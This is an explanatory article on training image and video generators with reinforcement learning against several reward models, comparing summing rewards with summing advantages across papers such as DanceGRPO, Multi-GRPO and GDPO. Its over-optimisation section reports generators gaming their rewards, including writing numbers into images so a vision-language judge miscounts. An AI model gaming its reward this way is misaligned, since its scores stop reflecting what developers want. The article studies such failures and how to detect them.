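# Training image and video generators against several reward models at once

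## What does it mean to train an image generator on several reward models?

A text-to-image generator first learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures, and a video generator from captioned clips. This pretraining teaches it to produce things that resemble its data. Users usually also want a picture that people like, four giraffes when the prompt asks for four, or a sign with the words spelled correctly. Since 2023, researchers have often added a further stage of training to meet these goals. The generator makes images, a second program called the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights so that it produces more images like those that scored well. The reward model may be a neural network that predicts which of two images people would choose, or a short script that runs an object detector.

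A single reward model measures only part of what makes an image good, and training can exploit its mistakes. Many developers therefore use several reward models. Each generated image gets a score from each model, and some rule has to combine these scores into one training signal.

### How the generators work

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, the developers mix a clean image $x$ with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$, and the network learns to estimate the noise in the mixture. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, typically over a few dozen steps.

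Flow models reach the same end by a simpler path. In the usual variant, rectified flow, a straight line joins a real image $x_0$ to a noise sample $x_1$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The network $v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$, where $c$ is the prompt, learns to predict the velocity along that line, $x_1 - x_0$, by minimising the squared error. Generation starts at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocity back to $t=0$. FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the video generator HunyuanVideo all work this way. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, after a rescaling of variables, the sampling step in both families is the network output times the change in noise level, so one training algorithm can serve both.

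### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each state. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, put denoising into this form for arbitrary rewards, building on a derivation by Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), maps the terms as follows, with steps counted down from $T$ to 0:

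- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, $s_t = (c, t, x_t)$.
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, $a_t = x_{t-1}$.
- The policy is the sampler itself, $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$.
- The reward is $r(x_0, c)$ for the finished image and zero at every step before it.

Splitting generation into steps makes probabilities computable. Finding the exact probability of a finished image would require adding up every noise path that could lead to it, which is infeasible. In a single step of a standard diffusion sampler, the network predicts a mean and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of known variance. The log-probability of the step is therefore, up to a constant, minus the squared distance between the sampled image and the predicted mean, divided by twice the variance. Training can raise the probability of steps on paths that ended in a high reward and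 lower it for the rest. The procedure uses only the reward model's output, so the reward model can be any function that returns a number.

### Why a flow model needs added noise

The standard sampler of a flow model follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), $dx_t = v_\theta\,dt$, so the starting noise determines the image. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the training method does not work with this sampler. The probability of a step takes a lot of computation, because it requires an estimate of the divergence of the velocity field. The more serious problem is a lack of exploration, since the starting noise is the only source of randomness.

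Xue and colleagues start all images for a prompt from the same noise, because different starting noise led to unstable training and reward hacking in their video runs. With this set-up, a deterministic sampler would return the same image every time, so there would be nothing to compare.

Both groups solve this by replacing the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

$$dx_t = \Big(v_\theta(x_t,t) - \tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla \log p_t(x_t)\Big)dt + \sigma_t\,dw.$$

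The last term adds random noise, whose size $\sigma_t$ the developer sets. Alone, this noise would spread the images out and spoil them. The term with $\nabla \log p_t$, the direction in which noisy images become more probable, counteracts the spreading (generation runs from $t=1$ down to $t=0$, so $dt$ is negative). In continuous time, the distribution of images at every noise level is then exactly the same as under the ODE. Computing $\nabla \log p_t$ takes no extra network, because in a rectified flow the predicted velocity already determines it: $\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = -\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)/t$.

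Each step is now a Gaussian, as in a diffusion model. Liu and colleagues found that adding too little noise at each step slowed learning, while adding too much degraded the images until the reward fell to zero and training failed. They also found that training can use rough images. Sampling with 10 steps instead of 40 made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward, and the trained model still uses 40 steps when people generate images with it.

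The conversion remains common, and both *AdaGRPO* (2026) and *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) start from it. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) instead trains flow models while keeping the deterministic sampler.

### The GRPO objective for one reward

Most of the work on combining rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came from the training of language models on mathematics. Older policy-gradient methods such as PPO train a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that memory by generating a group of $G$ images for the same prompt and judging each against the others. With $r_i$ the reward of image $i$, its advantage is

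$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In an invented example, four images have rewards of 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36. Subtracting the mean, 0.33, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.022, gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Multiplying all four rewards by 100 would give the same advantages, so the units of a single reward don't affect them.

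Each denoising step $t$ of each image $i$ contributes the term

$$J_t^i(\theta) = \min\big(\rho_t^i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t^i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The objective that training maximises is the average of these terms over the $T$ steps of an image, the $G$ images of a group and all the prompts. The ratio

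$$\rho_t^i = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^i \mid x_t^i, c)}{p_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(x_{t-1}^i \mid x_t^i, c)}$$

compares how probable the step is under the current weights $\theta$ with how probable it was under the weights $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$ that generated the image. If $A_i$ is positive, the objective grows as the step becomes more probable. If $A_i$ is negative, it grows as the step becomes less probable. The clipping removes any further gain once the ratio has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ in the favoured direction, so one lucky image can't drag the model far in a single update. Xue and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001, with 12 images per prompt.

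$A_i$ has no index for the step. The reward is computed only from the finished image, and the standard method applies the same $A_i$ to every step of the path.

The final term is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference version $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before this stage. Because each step is a Gaussian with the same variance under both versions, the penalty reduces to the squared difference between their predicted velocities, times a factor that depends on the noise level. Xue and colleagues leave it out by default because they saw little difference without it. Liu and colleagues keep it and report that removing it does substantial damage.

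### What the reward models measure

The most common reward models predict human preference. HPS-v2.1 and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text to represent matching images and captions as similar vectors. HPS-v2.1 belongs to the Human Preference Score series. For version 2 of that series, *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) reports that annotators made about 798,000 pairwise choices among the outputs of nine generators and some real photographs. *HPSv3* (2025) notes that this dataset includes low-quality real images but no high-quality photographs. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a large set of human choices between images made from the same prompt.

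ImageReward, which Jiazheng Xu and colleagues published in 2023, was an early model of this kind. It builds on BLIP, another image-and-text network, and was trained on about 137,000 expert comparisons. The LAION aesthetics predictor is closely related, but it scores images without using the prompt. It is a linear model on CLIP features, fitted to 176,000 human ratings.

The simplest measure of how well an image matches its prompt is the CLIP score, the similarity that the original CLIP assigns to the image and its text. It involves no preference data. HPS-v2.1, PickScore and the aesthetics predictor are also based on CLIP models, so there's no reason to assume that the four scores have independent errors.

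Some rewards check facts. On GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects, colours and positions, a detector finds the objects in the image and a rule marks the result. For counting, Liu and colleagues use

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of objects in the prompt and $N_{\text{gen}}$ the number in the image. Three giraffes out of four earn 0.75. For lettering, a text reader transcribes the image, and the reward is $\max(1 - N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\,0)$, with $N_e$ the number of character edits needed to correct the transcript and $N_{\text{ref}}$ now the length of the requested text. The detector and the reader are trained networks and can err, but the rules on top of them learned nothing from taste.

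The last class is vision-language models, which take an image and answer in text. Black and colleagues had one such model, LLaVA, describe each generated image, and rewarded the similarity between that description and the prompt. Later models score images more directly. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes some that output a number, such as UnifiedReward, and others that turn the probability of an answer word like "yes" into a score. For video, Xue and colleagues used VideoAlign, which gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the text. They dropped the text score because it was too unstable.

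### Over-optimisation

A reward model is a proxy for a quality its users care about. Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, happens when the reward keeps rising while that quality stops improving or gets worse.

The best-known visual example comes from HPS-v2.1. When Xue and colleagues trained on it alone, the generator's pictures took on a glossy, unnatural look that they call "oily". In one of their comparisons, for the prompt "A photo of cup", adding the CLIP score to the training kept the cup looking more like a photograph but lowered the HPS-v2.1 score. Xue and colleagues selected these pictures, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure it. Hong and colleagues saw a similar problem, over-saturated and unrealistic colour, after training Janus-Pro on HPS. Janus-Pro belongs to neither family and builds an image token by token, so the reward model is a more likely cause than any one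 generator. The lack of good photographs in the version 2 data may contribute, though this is conjecture.

Vision-language judges have a distinct weakness, in that they can treat text in an image as evidence of what the image shows. Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, with LLaVA as the judge. The generator began to write the number into the picture, and LLaVA treated the writing as evidence of the count. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

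Because the training reward goes up in all these cases, researchers need a held-out measure to detect the problem: a score or human judgement that played no part in training. Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward and checked with the LAION aesthetics predictor. For one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 calls to the reward model. Liu and colleagues found a starker case with the GenEval reward. Training raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.95 both with and without the KL penalty, so GenEval alone could not distinguish the two models. On DeQA, a separate automatic measure of image quality, the model trained with the penalty scored 4.01, close to the original model's 4.07, while the model trained without it scored 2.77.

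### Three ways to train on the scores

GRPO and DDPO are policy-gradient methods. They need only the score's value, not its gradient, so developers can use a preference network together with an object counter or a text reader and combine the scores by any rule they like.

Backpropagation through the reward model uses more information. It computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the score and passes that gradient back into the generator. ImageReward introduced one such method, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), alongside its scorer, and DRaFT is another. Several rewards can be combined in a weighted sum, but each must be differentiable, which rules out edit distances and object counts in their plain form. Backpropagation also takes a lot of memory, especially for video. Hong and colleagues cite a hypothesis from earlier work that these methods are more prone to reward hacking because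 they follow the reward model's gradient directly.

The remaining approach trains the generator on preference pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes two images for the same prompt, a winner and a loser, and makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. Reward models can pick the winner instead of people, but if there are several, they must all score the same image higher, or someone has to merge their scores first. DPO also treats a narrow win the same as a clear one.

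Xue and colleagues compared the training methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with HPS-v2.1 as the only reward. ReFL raised the score from 0.239 to 0.357, just short of their own GRPO method, while their online version of DPO reached only 0.241. They implemented the rival methods themselves and measured only the reward used in training, so a high score could partly reflect over-optimisation.

In that paper, from May 2025, they wrote that production models relied mostly on DPO and ReFL because earlier policy-gradient methods had been unstable at scale. A year later, at least some large systems were being trained with policy-gradient methods. One is JoyAI-Image, a model from the Chinese retailer JD for understanding, generating and editing images, with a 16-billion-parameter generator. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JoyAI-Image*, describe a last stage of text-to-image training that mainly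 follows Flow-GRPO and uses several reward models, including one for aesthetic quality and one for agreement with the prompt. They use several for balance, since the scores are meant to complement each other. However, their formula for the advantage contains a single reward $R$, and in describing this stage they don't specify whether they sum the raw scores or, as in *DanceGRPO*, the advantages.

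## How does summing advantages differ from summing rewards?

When several reward models score each image, the developer has to choose when to combine the scores into one number. Summing rewards adds the scores and then normalises the total within the group, while summing advantages normalises each model's scores within the group before adding them. The order can change which images training makes more probable.

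### The two formulas

Suppose $K$ reward models score a group of $G$ images. Write $r_i^k$ for the score that model $k$ gives image $i$, $\mu^k$ and $\sigma^k$ for the mean and standard deviation of that model's scores within the group, and $w_k$ for the weight the developer assigns to the model. Summing rewards forms the total $R_i = \sum_k w_k r_i^k$ and normalises it as if it came from one reward model. Summing advantages normalises each model's scores and then adds the results:

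$$\begin{aligned}
\text{summing rewards:}\quad A_i &= \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} \\[4pt]
\text{summing advantages:}\quad A_i &= \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{r_i^k-\mu^k}{\sigma^k}
\end{aligned}$$

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the first line also equals $\sum_k w_k (r_i^k-\mu^k)/\sigma_R$, where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the totals. The two rules therefore differ only in the denominator. Summing rewards divides every model's deviations by $\sigma_R$, while summing advantages divides each model's deviations by that model's own $\sigma^k$.

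The average level of a reward doesn't affect the advantages under either rule. If one model gave every image in the group ten extra points, its mean would also rise by ten, and the advantages would stay the same. The two rules can rank the images differently only when some models' scores are more widely spread within the group than others'.

### DanceGRPO's algorithm

Xue and colleagues published the second rule in May 2025 as part of DanceGRPO. One iteration of their training runs as follows:

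1. Draw a batch of prompts, 32 in their settings, and save a copy of the generator's current weights.
2. With the saved copy, generate a group of images for each prompt.
3. Score every image with each of the $K$ reward models.
4. Give each image the advantage $A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_i^k-\mu^k)/\sigma^k$.
5. Pick a random 60% of the denoising steps and, at each of them, adjust the weights to increase the clipped objective with this $A_i$.

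Only steps 3 and 4 differ from training on one reward. The sum in step 4 is unweighted, so $w_k = 1$ for every reward model. An appendix clarifies that each image is compared with images of the same prompt, not with the whole batch.

The paper sums advantages rather than rewards because reward models often work on different scales. For example, the original HunyuanVideo averages 4.51 on VideoAlign's visual-quality score and 1.37 on its motion score, while the original FLUX averages 0.304 on HPS-v2.1. Average levels cancel, so scale matters only through the spread of the scores, but a model that produces larger numbers will often produce larger differences too. Xue and colleagues also say that the rule stabilises training and gives more balanced images. Their experiments compare two rewards with one but never compare summing advantages with summing rewards, so this claim is untested in the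 paper.

### Two rankings of the same four images

In a hypothetical example of the division's effect, four images for one prompt are scored for text accuracy and human preference, and both rewards have a weight of 1.

| Image | Text accuracy | Preference | Total | Advantage, summing rewards | Advantage, summing advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 1.84 | 1.41 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
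| 3 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.36 | −0.03 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −1.41 | −0.07 |

Summing the rewards gives totals with a mean of 1.37 and a standard deviation of 0.332. Image 1's total is 0.47 above the mean, and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 1.41. The text scores range over a full point and the preference scores over only 0.06, so the totals follow the text scores almost exactly.

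Summing advantages means normalizing each set of scores separately before adding them. The text scores have a standard deviation of 0.354 and become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The preference scores have a standard deviation of only 0.022 and become −1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and 1.34. Adding the two lists gives the last column. Image 2 now ranks first, and image 3 has dropped below image 4, which has no correct text.

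The ranking changes because dividing text accuracy by 0.354 and preference by 0.022 makes a point of preference count about 16 times as much as a point of text accuracy. Image 1's lead of 0.5 on text becomes 1.41 after normalisation, while image 2's lead of 0.04 on preference becomes 1.79.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the developer wants. It's a bad result for a generator meant to make posters and signs, because the highest advantage goes to an image with half its text wrong, and the only image with correct text is barely reinforced. But if the developer added the preference model to protect the look of the pictures, summing rewards doesn't do that here. Across the four images, its advantages have a correlation of −0.94 with the preference scores, so training on this group would push the generator towards images that people like less.

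Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived the general formula behind such numbers. Their paper appeared in September 2025, four months after DanceGRPO, and uses the same unweighted sum of advantages for bandit problems and language models. Under summing rewards with equal weights, the correlation between reward $k$ and the advantage is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(r^k, A) = \frac{(\sigma^k)^2 + \sum_{j\neq k}\operatorname{Cov}(r^k, r^j)}{\sigma_R\,\sigma^k}.$$

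If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation reduces to $\sigma^k/\sigma_R$, the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the summed reward. In the paper's example, two random rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so the advantage depends almost entirely on the second reward. When advantages are summed instead, each of $K$ uncorrelated rewards has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the result, which is 0.71 for both rewards in this example.

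Summing advantages can give two rewards equal but weak influence when they conflict. In the four-image group, the text and preference rewards are almost opposed, with a correlation of −0.95, so each has a correlation of just 0.16 with the final advantage.

Ichihara and colleagues also prove that when advantages are summed, multiplying one reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the order of the samples. Summing rewards lacks this property, which matters because the units of a preference model are arbitrary. PickScore, for example, gives typical images about 22. *Multi-GRPO* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides that score by 26 before training so that it lies near the 0-to-1 range of the other rewards.

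Suppose the preference column above is PickScore divided by 26, and a developer forgets to divide. The raw preference scores are then 21.84, 22.88, 22.36 and 23.40. Summing rewards now gives advantages of −1.04, 0.96, −0.96 and 1.04. Image 4 moves from last to first and image 1 from first to last, although each reward model still ranks the images in the same order. Summing advantages gives the same values as before.

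### What the sum of advantages optimises

Dividing by $\sigma^k$ also changes the goal of training. Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, worked out what that goal is, as a step towards a method for correlated rewards. Leave out the clipping and the KL penalty for the moment. For a prompt $x$, the average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

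where $y$ is one complete sample from the generator. Insert the sum of advantages for $A$. Subtracting the mean $\mu^k$ has no effect on average, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the generator's own samples. If one treats the standard deviation $\sigma_k(x)$ as a constant, it moves outside the average. What remains for each reward is the ordinary gradient of its expected value, multiplied by $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$. Training therefore follows

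$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^k(x,y)\big]\right].$$

Olaleye and colleagues state the result for language models, but it also holds for image generators if $y$ is the whole denoising path. The log-probability of that path is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps.

The same steps applied to summing rewards give $\frac{1}{\sigma_R(x)}\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}[r^k]$ for each prompt. Some prompts still count for more than others because $\sigma_R(x)$ varies, but within every prompt the rewards keep the relative weights $w_k$ that the developer set. Summing advantages changes these relative weights from prompt to prompt, giving a reward more weight on prompts where it barely varies.

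In the four-image group, the effective weights are 2.8 on text accuracy and 45 on preference. Another prompt may reverse the imbalance. Suppose a group has twelve images of a shop sign, eleven spelled correctly and one with a single wrong letter. The text scores have a tiny spread, and dividing by it gives the faulty image a text advantage of −3.3. The advantage would still be −3.3 if the faulty sign were gibberish, because when eleven scores are equal and one is lower, the lower one normalises to $-\sqrt{11}$ however large the gap. Summing advantages therefore treats one wrong letter and gibberish alike, whereas summing rewards would penalise the gibberish more heavily relative to any difference in preference. If all twelve signs are correct, the text reward has no spread and contributes nothing.

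Dividing each reward by its standard deviation within the group suits preference models in one respect. Images for the same prompt often look similar and get similar scores, and the division keeps those small differences from being outweighed by a reward with a wide range. But the differences may be noise, which the division also magnifies, as *Pref-GRPO* (2025) points out. For rewards that are either 0 or 1, the effective weights hardly change. Olaleye and colleagues calculate that in a group of four, the standard deviation of such a reward is 0.50 or 0.58 whenever it isn't zero.

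The formula for $J$ is idealised. The standard deviation is treated as a constant, but it is computed from the same samples that it normalises. The formula also ignores clipping, which never takes effect in Olaleye and colleagues' runs because they use each batch for a single update. Xue and colleagues make four updates per iteration, so clipping can matter there. The objective also changes during training. As the generator's images for a prompt get more similar scores on one reward, that reward's $\sigma_k(x)$ shrinks and its effective weight on the prompt grows, even though $w_k$ stays fixed.

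The two rules give the weights different meanings. Olaleye and colleagues note that if $w_k$ is meant to set the value of one point of raw reward, only summing rewards does this. When advantages are summed, $w_k$ sets the value of one standard deviation of that reward, measured separately for each prompt. This makes sense for a preference score, because nobody can say what a gain of 0.01 on HPS-v2.1 amounts to. It makes less sense for text accuracy or object counts, where a raw score of 0.5 already has a meaning to the people who set the goal.

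A middle option is to divide each reward by its standard deviation over the whole batch of prompts. Olaleye and colleagues show that the effective weights are then $w_k/\sigma_k$ with one $\sigma_k$ for all prompts, which removes the arbitrary units without letting the rewards' relative weights change from one prompt to the next.

### The information-loss argument

In January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *GDPO* that summing rewards before normalising them loses information, even if all the rewards share a scale. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), sums advantages and then normalises the result again across the batch. They tested it only on language models.

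Their example has two samples per prompt and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, so each sample has a total of 0, 1 or 2. Consider a group with totals of 0 and 1, and another with totals of 0 and 2. Summing rewards gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both. Yet the better sample in the second group met both goals, and the better one in the first group met only one. GDPO's first stage gives ±0.71 in the first group and ±1.41 in the second, so that meeting both goals earns a stronger push. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$. With the convention used for the four images above, they would be ±1 and ±2.)

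Liu, Dong and colleagues then count how many distinct sets of advantages each rule can produce. The count is higher for GDPO, and the gap widens as they add samples or rewards. They also consider leaving out the standard deviation, as some variants of GRPO do. This gives the two groups in the example different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1, but only slightly increases the number of distinct sets as the groups grow.

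One of the paper's examples is wrong. It gives three samples rewards of (1, 1, 0) on the first goal and (0, 0, 1) on the second, so every total is 1. Summing rewards gives all three samples an advantage of zero, and the paper says that GDPO gives non-zero values. Each reward does have non-zero advantages on its own, but the second reward is 0 wherever the first is 1 and 1 wherever the first is 0, so the two sets of advantages are opposites and cancel when added. The same happens with any two equally weighted rewards whose total is the same for every sample in the group.

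In *BalCapRL* (May 2026), Ye, Saveris and colleagues extended the argument to continuous rewards, which are the usual case for images. Their model writes image captions, and its three rewards measure correctness, coverage and language quality. They prove that if the other samples in a group stay fixed, summing rewards makes a sample's advantage depend only on its total reward. The result requires at least three samples. With two, normalising a single reward preserves only which sample scored higher.

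Suppose image 2 in the four-image group, which scored 0.5 on text and 0.88 on preference, is replaced with an image that scores 0.54 and 0.84. The total is still 1.38, so summing rewards gives the new image the same advantage of 0.03. With summed advantages, the image's advantage falls from 0.45 to −0.73, because the new image is tied for the worst preference score in the group.

If the total reward expresses what the developer wants, the missing distinction is not a loss, because two images with equal totals are equally good and should get equal advantages. Summing advantages also ignores some differences, since any two images in a group with the same value of $\sum_k w_k r_i^k/\sigma^k$ receive the same advantage, however different their individual scores are. A larger number of distinct values shows that GDPO responds to more features of a group, but only experiments can show whether the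 additional responses are useful.

The point about totals of 0 and 2 also depends on the implementation. The textbook formula for summing rewards divides by each group's own standard deviation, so a gap of 2 produces the same advantages as a gap of 1. According to *CANDOR* (2026), the Flow-GRPO code subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Gaps of 1 and 2 in two groups from the same batch would then remain different, though equal totals within a group would still get equal advantages. Comparisons that use Flow-GRPO as the example of summing rewards may therefore test a rule that loses less information than the formula implies.

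### How large the sum becomes

Each reward's advantages have a standard deviation of 1 within the group, but their sum usually doesn't. Olaleye and colleagues give its variance, where $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between rewards $j$ and $k$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(A) = \sum_{k} w_k^2 + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j w_k\,\rho_{jk}.$$

With $K$ rewards of weight 1, the standard deviation of the summed advantage is $\sqrt{K}$ if the rewards are uncorrelated and $K$ if they agree perfectly. Moving from one reward to four therefore makes the advantages two to four times as large, unless the rewards conflict. The published variants of the rule differ mainly in how they handle this growth. The last two columns of the table give the standard deviation of the advantage with four rewards of weight 1.

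| Method | Date | Combined advantage | Uncorrelated rewards | Rewards in full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | May 2025 | $\sum_k A_i^k$ | 2 | 4 |
| MO-GRPO | September 2025 | $\sum_k A_i^k$ | 2 | 4 |
| Multi-GRPO | November 2025 | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m w_m A_i^m$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| GDPO | January 2026 | $\sum_k w_k A_i^k$, normalised across the batch | 1 | 1 |

DanceGRPO and MO-GRPO let the summed advantage grow as reward models are added. This growth matters most in methods that use a KL penalty, because doubling every advantage has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as halving the penalty's weight, $\beta$. It matters less in DanceGRPO, which normally has no KL penalty and uses the AdamW optimiser. AdamW scales each update by the size of recent gradients, which cancels much of the effect of multiplying every advantage by a constant.

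Lyu and colleagues apply the rule to Stable Diffusion 3.5 with three rewards, for spelling, for the colour of the lettering and for PickScore. They call the fault in summing rewards "reward-mixing" and their remedy reward-based grouping. With $M$ the number of rewards, they use

$$A_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\frac{r_i^m-\mu^m}{\sigma^m},$$

and describe the factor $1/M$ as a way to keep the overall size comparable as the number of rewards grows. It does so exactly only if the rewards agree completely. For uncorrelated rewards it overcorrects, and the standard deviation falls to $1/\sqrt{M}$, or 0.58 with three. The factor doesn't alter the ranking of the images. Lyu and colleagues themselves note that, for a small and fixed number of rewards, a change in the learning rate could often replace it. A version without the factor did better on all three rewards in their tests. They suggest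 that dividing by $M$ usefully damps noisy updates when rewards conflict, but weakens a good signal when they agree.

GDPO measures the size of the sum instead of guessing it from the number of rewards. After adding the advantages for sample $i$ of each prompt, it computes

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{A_i - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The subtraction has no effect in principle, because the advantages in every group already add up to zero. The division is what matters, and it keeps the typical size near 1 for any number of rewards and any correlation between them. Liu, Dong and colleagues report that training sometimes failed to converge when they left this step out.

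Several papers have proposed the same rule. Lyu and colleagues describe their work as the first to study several rewards in the context of Flow-GRPO, although the DanceGRPO paper, which they cite, had already normalised each reward separately. In the same month as GDPO, *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) proposed the rule for models that reason about images in text, under the name Multi-reward Normalization. It was motivated by the concern that a reward for correct formatting soon saturates and then dominates the total. This is only partly right, because the formatting reward can dominate only while it still varies between samples. Once every sample gets the full formatting score, subtracting the mean cancels that reward, whether the rewards are summed before or after normalising.

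*Flow-Factory* (Ping, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a training library for flow models, released in February 2026, that offers both a weighted sum and GDPO-style normalisation. Developers choose between them with a setting in a configuration file.

All three ways of scaling the sum of advantages leave some groups with a larger standard deviation than others. Under the textbook form of summing rewards, every group has a standard deviation of 1, whether or not its rewards agree. Under summing advantages, the four-image group has a standard deviation of only 0.32 because its two rewards conflict, while a group on which they agreed would reach 2. Dividing by $M$, or by the standard deviation of the batch, shrinks both numbers by the same factor, so the ratio stays at about six to one. Prompts on which the reward models agree therefore influence the generator more than prompts on which they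 conflict. A developer may welcome this, since agreement between two models is some reason to trust them. But it also means that training is slowest on prompts where making the text accurate makes the picture less pleasing, and these may be the cases that led the developer to use two rewards.

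## Does summing advantages train better than summing rewards?

In image experiments, summing advantages has raised the rewards that summing rewards neglected, usually while slightly lowering the reward that had dominated. It is less clear that the images are better overall. Ban, Xie and colleagues found almost no difference when they compared the two versions using a judge that had not scored images during training.

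### Coloured lettering with three rewards

Lyu and colleagues compared summing advantages with summing rewards on a task where two rewards vary over a wide range and one over a narrow range. They took Flow-GRPO's prompts for images containing text and added a colour for the text, chosen from ten. The resulting dataset, OCR-Color-10, has 17,641 training prompts and 914 test prompts. The first reward is text accuracy, measured by edit distance. The second is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" to a question about the colour, such as "purple text?". The third is PickScore divided by 26.

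The Multi-GRPO paper trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 4,200 steps. The baseline was Flow-GRPO on the sum of the three raw rewards, each with a weight of 1. Multi-GRPO sums advantages instead, and also changes how the generator samples images. The last two rows of the table are variants of Multi-GRPO.

| Version | Text accuracy | Colour | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.654 | 0.814 | 22.24 |
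| Summing rewards | 0.943 | 0.947 | 22.59 |
| Multi-GRPO | 0.938 | 0.952 | 23.31 |
| Multi-GRPO without the factor $1/M$ | 0.955 | 0.984 | 23.78 |
| Multi-GRPO with later branching | 0.903 | 0.945 | 23.17 |

Summing rewards raised PickScore by only 0.35, while Multi-GRPO raised it by 1.07. Text accuracy was slightly lower with Multi-GRPO, at 0.9382 against 0.9428.

PickScore barely moved in the baseline because of how the rewards are scaled. One wrong letter in a ten-letter sign lowers the text reward by 0.1. PickScore is divided by 26 before it is added to the sum, so an image needs 2.6 more PickScore points to make up for that letter, which is more than twice what Multi-GRPO gained in its whole training run.

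The baseline's code may have reduced PickScore's influence further. Flow-GRPO's implementation, as *CANDOR* describes it, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, whereas the textbook formula divides by the standard deviation within each group. If every image in a group has the right text in the right colour, only PickScore determines the advantages. If the rescaled PickScore has a standard deviation of 0.01 in that group and the batch has one of 0.2, Flow-GRPO's code would make the advantages a twentieth as large as the textbook formula would. Multi-GRPO would make them a third as large. Lyu and colleagues write the textbook formula for their baseline, so this explanation applies only if they ran the released code unchanged.

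### Separating the effect of tree-shaped sampling

Flow-GRPO generates every image independently, from noise to finished picture. Multi-GRPO branches some denoising paths. By default, a path splits into three and each branch later splits into two, so six images share a beginning. It then scores an early state by the average reward of the images that descend from it, which is a more reliable estimate than the reward of a single image.

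Tree-shaped sampling can raise PickScore without any change in how rewards are combined. When Lyu and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore alone, the model scored 24.24 with tree-shaped sampling and 23.65 with ordinary sampling.

The ablation on OCR-Color-10 adds the two changes one at a time. Tree-shaped sampling with summed rewards improved all three scores somewhat, but PickScore only modestly. Normalising each reward separately then raised PickScore further, but may have reduced text accuracy. In another test, tree-shaped sampling with summed rewards reached 0.946 after 4,000 steps, slightly above the full method's 0.938 after 4,200.

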